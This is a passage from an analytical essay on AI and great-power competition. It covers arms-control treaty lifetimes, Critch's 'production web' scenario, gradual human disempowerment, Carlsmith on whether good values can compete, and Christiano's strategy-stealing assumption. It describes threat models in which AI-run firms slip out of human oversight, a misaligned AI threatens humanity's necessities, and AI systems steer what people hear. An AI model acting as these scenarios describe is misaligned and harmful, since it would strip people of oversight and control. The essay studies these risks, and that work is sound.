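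Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, are pessimistic about ordinary arms control because civilian and military AI often look identical. To check that a country was complying, inspectors would have to see its commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. This would help rivals monitor weapons, but it would do little about a general-purpose system that a government could quickly turn to military use.

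### Two powers, several or one

The number of AI powers may also affect whether they can keep their agreements. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows its main rival and watches it constantly. It can also respond to a threat by building up its own forces, without relying on allies that may desert it or drag it into their wars, as allies did in 1914.

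Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. With more powers, each has more partners, and a country that opposes another on one issue may need its help on the next. Governments also have limited attention. If there are two powers, each can give the other its full attention, but if there are five, each can give any one rival only a quarter of its attention on average. If a quarrel needs a certain amount of attention to grow into a war, there will be fewer wars when there are more powers.

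The argument remains unsettled because modern history includes only one long period with two dominant powers, the Cold War, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it. They did not fight a direct war, but nobody can tell how much of this was due to there being only two of them and how much to their weapons.

AI could strengthen both sides of the argument. Two powers would find it easier to design inspections and to know whom to blame for an attack. But any gain by one would be a loss for the other, and there would be no third power to help restore the balance. AI systems could also watch every rival at once, which would weaken Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention.

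The evidence on a single dominant power is just as thin. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American power after the Cold War was so great that no state would try to match it, and that this removed the main cause of great-power war. Monteiro replied in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly against weaker states that had no powerful protector. Both claims can be true, because a dominant power may prevent war between great powers while often fighting small wars. But American dominance lasted only about two decades before China's rise began to erode it, so it is weak evidence on whether one power could keep the peace for a century.

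### Whether the long peace was luck

Great powers have fought no war on the scale of the world wars since 1945. Aaron Clauset tested whether this is unusual in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using records of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Very large wars have always been rare and irregular, so long gaps can occur by chance. He calculated that the pattern since 1945 would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

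The record of major wars between great powers is hard to interpret. As a rough example, if such wars started at random about once every 40 years, there would be a 13% chance of going 81 years without one. A peace that long would be somewhat lucky, but not lucky enough to rule out an unchanged underlying risk, although the risk may still have changed. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård analysed the full range of war sizes and found evidence that wars had become less deadly, most probably from about 1950.

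Bear Braumoeller was less hopeful in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but saw no sign that those conflicts had become less likely to grow. He warned that a war deadlier than either world war remained quite possible. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) suggests that uncertainty between rivals makes war possible but not inevitable, so when one crisis leads to war and a similar one does not, the difference may come down to chance.

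Several nuclear crises fit that description. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts its captain wanted to fire. In 1979, a training exercise made American computers show a full Soviet attack. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the case for ordering a nuclear response.

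Nobody knows how close any of these four incidents came to war. If each had a 5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one war would have been 19%. Optimists can credit safeguards for preventing war each time, but the safeguard was often a person who had a few minutes to doubt a machine, and a faster contest between AI systems could leave no time for that.

### How long agreements last

Arms-control agreements provide more direct evidence about promises between rivals. The table lists six that have ended.

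| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | It expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | It expired without a replacement |
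| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States withdrew |

These agreements lasted about 18 years on average. If agreements ended at random at that rate, only about 6% would survive 50 years. A list of agreements that have ended makes the record look worse than it is, because it omits those still in force, such as the Antarctic Treaty (since 1961) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (since 1970). But neither treaty requires evenly matched rivals to limit the weapons they most want.

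Several of the failures followed a change in power or technology. Japan left the naval treaty because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. By 2002 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States wanted missile defences that the 1972 treaty prohibited. By 2019 China had built many missiles of a type that the United States and Russia had agreed not to have.

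The Iran deal ended for a different reason. Iran was still complying in 2018 when Donald Trump, who took office after the deal was signed, withdrew the United States. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. An agreement can therefore fail within a few years even when inspections work and the balance of power hardly changes.

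Treaties can also become less effective before they end. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For the last six of its fifteen years, the treaty provided much less reassurance than its negotiators had intended.

Rivals sometimes fail to reach an agreement at all. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments find it easier to make promises they would have little reason to break. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Homeland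 Security News Wire's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, an extract from a RAND paper, calls this a modest step that later talks could build on. Compliance is hard to verify, but neither government gains much from letting AI make that decision.

A treaty can also lapse without catastrophe. The United States and Russia did not go to war when their missile treaties ended, because each could still retaliate. A lapse would be much more dangerous if the agreement were the only thing preventing one side from gaining a decisive advantage, as might be the case with a pause on superintelligence.

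These lifetimes come from a world in which military power changed slowly. The limits in New START were as relevant in 2026 as in 2011, since both countries still had broadly similar arsenals. If AI capability doubled every year for 15 years, it would grow about 33,000-fold, and small differences in speed would produce large gaps. If two countries started out equal, but one's capability doubled every ten months and the other's every twelve, the faster one would be eight times as capable after 15 years.

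Suppose an agreement fails because relative power shifts, and does so once one side has gained 50% on the other since signing. If relative power shifts by 3% a year, the agreement lasts almost 14 years, which is close to the lifetime of several treaties in the table. At 25% a year it lasts less than two years, and if relative power doubles every year it lasts seven months. The withdrawal clauses of the two missile treaties required six months' notice, which would take up most of those seven months.

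Rivals with fast-growing AI would therefore need agreements that adjust as power shifts. They could limit the difference between their growth rates, as Plan A tries to do, or have whichever side pulled ahead transfer chips and algorithms to the other. They would also have to measure relative power accurately every few months, and the stronger side would have to keep making transfers when it could most easily refuse.

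## Whether people could still deliberate under peaceful competition

A world of rival powers could avoid war and still be a poor setting for a long reflection. Deliberating takes time and money, so those who do it may lose influence to rivals who do not. If influence keeps passing to whoever deliberates least, people may no longer have the power to bring about what they want by the time they work out what that is.

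### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch described an early version of this worry in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The essay tells several stories in which humanity dies out even though no single person or AI system is responsible.

In the first story, software companies build AI assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. The assistants soon do most of the managers' work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so they automate too. Automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually this "production web" can run without anything from outside it. The workers retire on generous terms, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.

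Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators with little to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or just placate them. Antitrust law doesn't help because its test is harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

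In Critch's other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves and stay in business. In another, governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that fixing or closing one company would probably achieve little, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He leaves open how much pressure would be tolerable.

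In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch puts the chance of extinction from interactions of this kind at about 50%, even if each AI system obeys its creators and users. He adds another 15–25% for a single AI that escapes control, an estimate he raised after watching how Microsoft released its products. He thinks humanity has about a 20% chance of surviving the next fifty years, and less than 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. He offers no model for these estimates. A 20% chance of surviving fifty years corresponds to an average risk of about 3.2% a year, roughly fifteen times the annual risk that would give a 90% chance.

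A reader of the 2021 essay asked at what point in its story an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a company could automate as fully and trade as quickly as the rest. The objection exposes a gap in the story. Critch says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training, so it is unclear whether they obey anyone, and much of the disaster follows from that.

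Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, the owners could still cause damage that leaves them all worse off. Suppose each of 100 owners can earn 1 by running factories at full speed, but the pollution does 2 worth of harm, spread equally among all of them. Each owner suffers only 0.02 from their own pollution, so each does better by running the factories at full speed. But when all of them do, each earns 1 and loses 2. Governments deal with this problem inside their borders by limiting pollution, but nobody can impose a limit on rival powers.

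When a reader asked how humanity could avoid this outcome, Critch said he had no success story. His best guess was that humanity would need worldwide rules on computing power that left people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilisation. One commenter suggested asking safe AI systems to work out the necessary bargain, but added that this would fail if the systems were bad at such problems, which are partly philosophical.

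In the factory example, any competent negotiator would find the right rule immediately, since all 100 owners gain from it. Enforcing the rule would be harder, for the same reasons that rivals struggle to keep any agreement while their relative power changes. But the owners of obedient systems would need oxygen themselves, so they would have a strong reason to act before it ran out. Critch's 50% estimate therefore seems too high for systems that really obey, unless governments are almost incapable of agreeing even when everyone's survival depends on it.

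### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future long before they were in danger of extinction. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need human workers, audiences and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also help, but less. The need for people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

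Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people earn the money to buy it. If AI replaced human labour, most of that money would stop going to workers. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. Fewer people would train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. People might still grow richer from stocks or government payments while their share of total spending shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was booming.

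Cultures have depended on people in a similar way. Ideas needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

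Cultural change threatens a long reflection most directly because it affects how people think. If most people got their news, teaching and companionship from AI, they might debate their values for centuries while the AI systems determined the outcome by selecting what people heard. The systems could do this without planning to, because developers had trained them to hold people's attention.

Finally, governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that taxed AI companies could become just as independent of its citizens. Its AI police could predict and prevent protests. They would also never refuse an order, a concern Buterin shares. Elections could continue even if AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and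 advised the politicians who passed them.

Each of these losses speeds up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier. Attempts to repair one loss can deepen another. If a government supports everyone from taxes on AI, it replaces their lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that hardly needs them. If it protects people from AI propaganda, it gains more power over what they may say and hear. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

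The oil states are weaker evidence than they seem. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. Retired people in rich democracies also keep considerable political influence without working, because they vote. But Norway still has human police and soldiers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. These cases suggest that people can keep their rights after the state stops needing their labour, but they are little evidence about a state that no longer needs anyone's help to use force.

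The speed at which people lose influence also matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted AI progress. A slow decline gives people time to notice it, and voters could limit automation in courts, armies and government while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage voters from doing so, because a country that kept people in charge of its defence and administration would fear falling behind one that did not.

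A single world government would have no foreign competitors, so it could keep people in charge without falling behind. But it would not need its citizens any more than rival governments would need theirs, and unhappy citizens would have nowhere else to go. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good argument for limiting competition between powers, but a much weaker one for putting a single power in charge.

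### Whether good values can compete

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted that people will be unable to compete with advanced AI at almost any kind of work, but he distinguished the fate of human workers from the fate of human values. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children do not do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves what they care about. If AI systems worked for people in the same way, human values could remain influential after human labour had lost its economic importance.

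Those values might still put their holders at a disadvantage. Carlsmith distinguishes this from competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. All sides in an arms race would like to stop wasting money on weapons, so they have a reason to coordinate, and better technology may help them do it. Coordination fails when a rival wants the waste, as with the "locust-like" agents Carlsmith imagines, which value consuming resources as fast as possible. One of them might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose could not do the same without destroying most of what they wanted.

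No company or state today is quite like that, but competition could push some of them in that direction, because those that valued growth for its own sake would reinvest more. Other disadvantages are more familiar, such as when people with moral principles refuse to lie or steal and a rival does both. They also have to protect fragile human bodies, and they may spend effort on keeping their values from drifting. A rival that never stops to reflect can also pull ahead, even if it is making a mistake it would regret on reflection. This last disadvantage would apply to anyone who took part in a long reflection. One commenter on the talk gave the example of a race to launch space probes, which people who wanted to think first would probably lose.

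Carlsmith's remedy is to restrict the competition. Governments might forbid anyone to create agents that care only about growth, or limit military build-ups and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, because a power able to enforce such rules could also cause tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint.

He is less certain that a world of pure competition would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious. The commenter also thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, in which case people could keep most of what they had claimed. This figure is a guess, because nobody has experience of war between star systems.

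### The strategy-stealing assumption

The main argument that deliberation need not be a handicap comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. In 2019 Christiano applied a similar idea to competition between AI systems and called it the strategy-stealing assumption.

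Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources, and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People can use each 1% they control to do whatever the misaligned AI does to grow, so on average they should keep 99% of the total. They do not need to know yet what they want, because their AI systems can gather wealth, computing power and other resources that are useful for almost any purpose, and leave people in control of them. If people can always copy a rival's strategy in this way, a society can compete at full speed while its members deliberate, and use its share when they have decided.

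Christiano acknowledges that this could fail in several ways, most importantly if developers don't learn to align AI, because people would then have no trustworthy system to copy the strategy for them. People also need food, air and a tolerable climate. A misaligned AI that needed none of these could threaten to destroy them, and people might have no equally damaging threat to make in return. Many people also care less about the distant future than a rival AI might, so they would save less. Christiano thinks this loss happens only once, because whatever they save can grow as fast as anyone else's savings. In a later discussion, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed a good idea at the time.

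One critic in that discussion argued that obedience and competitiveness conflict, because an AI that respects its owner's present wishes will repeat the owner's mistakes, and people cannot copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that owners could give the AI a broader goal, such as gaining influence for them to use later while leaving them in control. The AI could then use methods its owners could not have devised. This answers the worry about competitiveness, but it makes people depend even more on alignment, because owners who cannot follow the strategy must rely on the AI to tell them whether they are still in control.

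### What deliberation costs in growth

The assumption also requires that deliberation not slow growth. Suppose two blocs start out equal. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10% a year. The other diverts a tenth of its investment to deliberation and grows by 9%. After *T* years, the slower bloc's share of their combined resources is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^*T*).

That comes to about 39% after 50 years and 14% after 200. The table shows how much the result depends on the amount diverted.

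| Investment diverted | Yearly growth | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| 10% | 9% | 39% | 29% | 14% |
| 30% | 7% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Paying people to think, argue and hold votes might well cost a rich society no more than the first row shows. A bloc would probably lose more by refusing to adopt each new technology until its citizens had considered the consequences. If this always put it five years behind a rival growing at 10%, the rival would be about 1.6 times as large and the cautious bloc would hold 38% of the total. Growing at 9% for 50 years would reduce its share by about as much, but with a fixed delay the share would not keep falling. A society that wants to deliberate for centuries should therefore prefer a fixed waiting period for new technology to a permanently lower growth rate.

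The slower bloc's losses in the table would also stop if both blocs stopped growing. At 9% a year, the slower bloc would be about 30 million times its original size after 200 years, far more than the Earth could support. If both blocs reached physical limits after 50 years, the slower one would keep the 39% share it had at that point. The main exception is space, where the larger bloc could claim new resources first and make its lead permanent, much as one country might by outgrowing the rest of the world.

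A smaller share matters partly because it makes a bloc less safe. After 200 years, the bloc in the main example would face a rival about six times its size. It could still be safe if its defences were strong enough, as small nuclear powers already deter much larger ones. But a bloc that diverted 30% of its investment would face a rival about 250 times its size, and few defences would be reliable against that.

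A slower-growing bloc would have less say over the long-term future even if it were perfectly safe. That might not matter to someone who mainly wants a good life on Earth, since the bloc would still be enormously rich, but it would matter a great deal to someone who cares about what happens to the rest of the galaxy. For them, falling behind would be harmless only if the blocs agreed that growth would not decide the outcome. The blocs could leave space unclaimed until the deliberation was over, or divide it equally in advance. The faster bloc could instead transfer a little under 0.5% of its wealth to the slower one each year to keep the two equal. The simplest agreement would have both blocs divert the same amount to deliberation, so that neither gained by deliberating less.

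The slower bloc should seek such an agreement early, while it still holds half the resources and can offer its rival an equal bargain. In 50 years it will have less to offer, and the rival will have more to give up. Plan A's cap on economic growth would work similarly, although its purpose is to preserve the balance of power.

An agreement between the blocs would not help people who were losing influence over their own governments and companies. To detect this loss, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much popular writing, music and film people still create. It would be reassuring if AI's share of the economy rose greatly while voters could still remove their governments and change the rules for AI companies. It would be alarming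 if wages fell as a share of output and governments began to replace human soldiers, police and judges before anyone had found another way to hold those governments to account.
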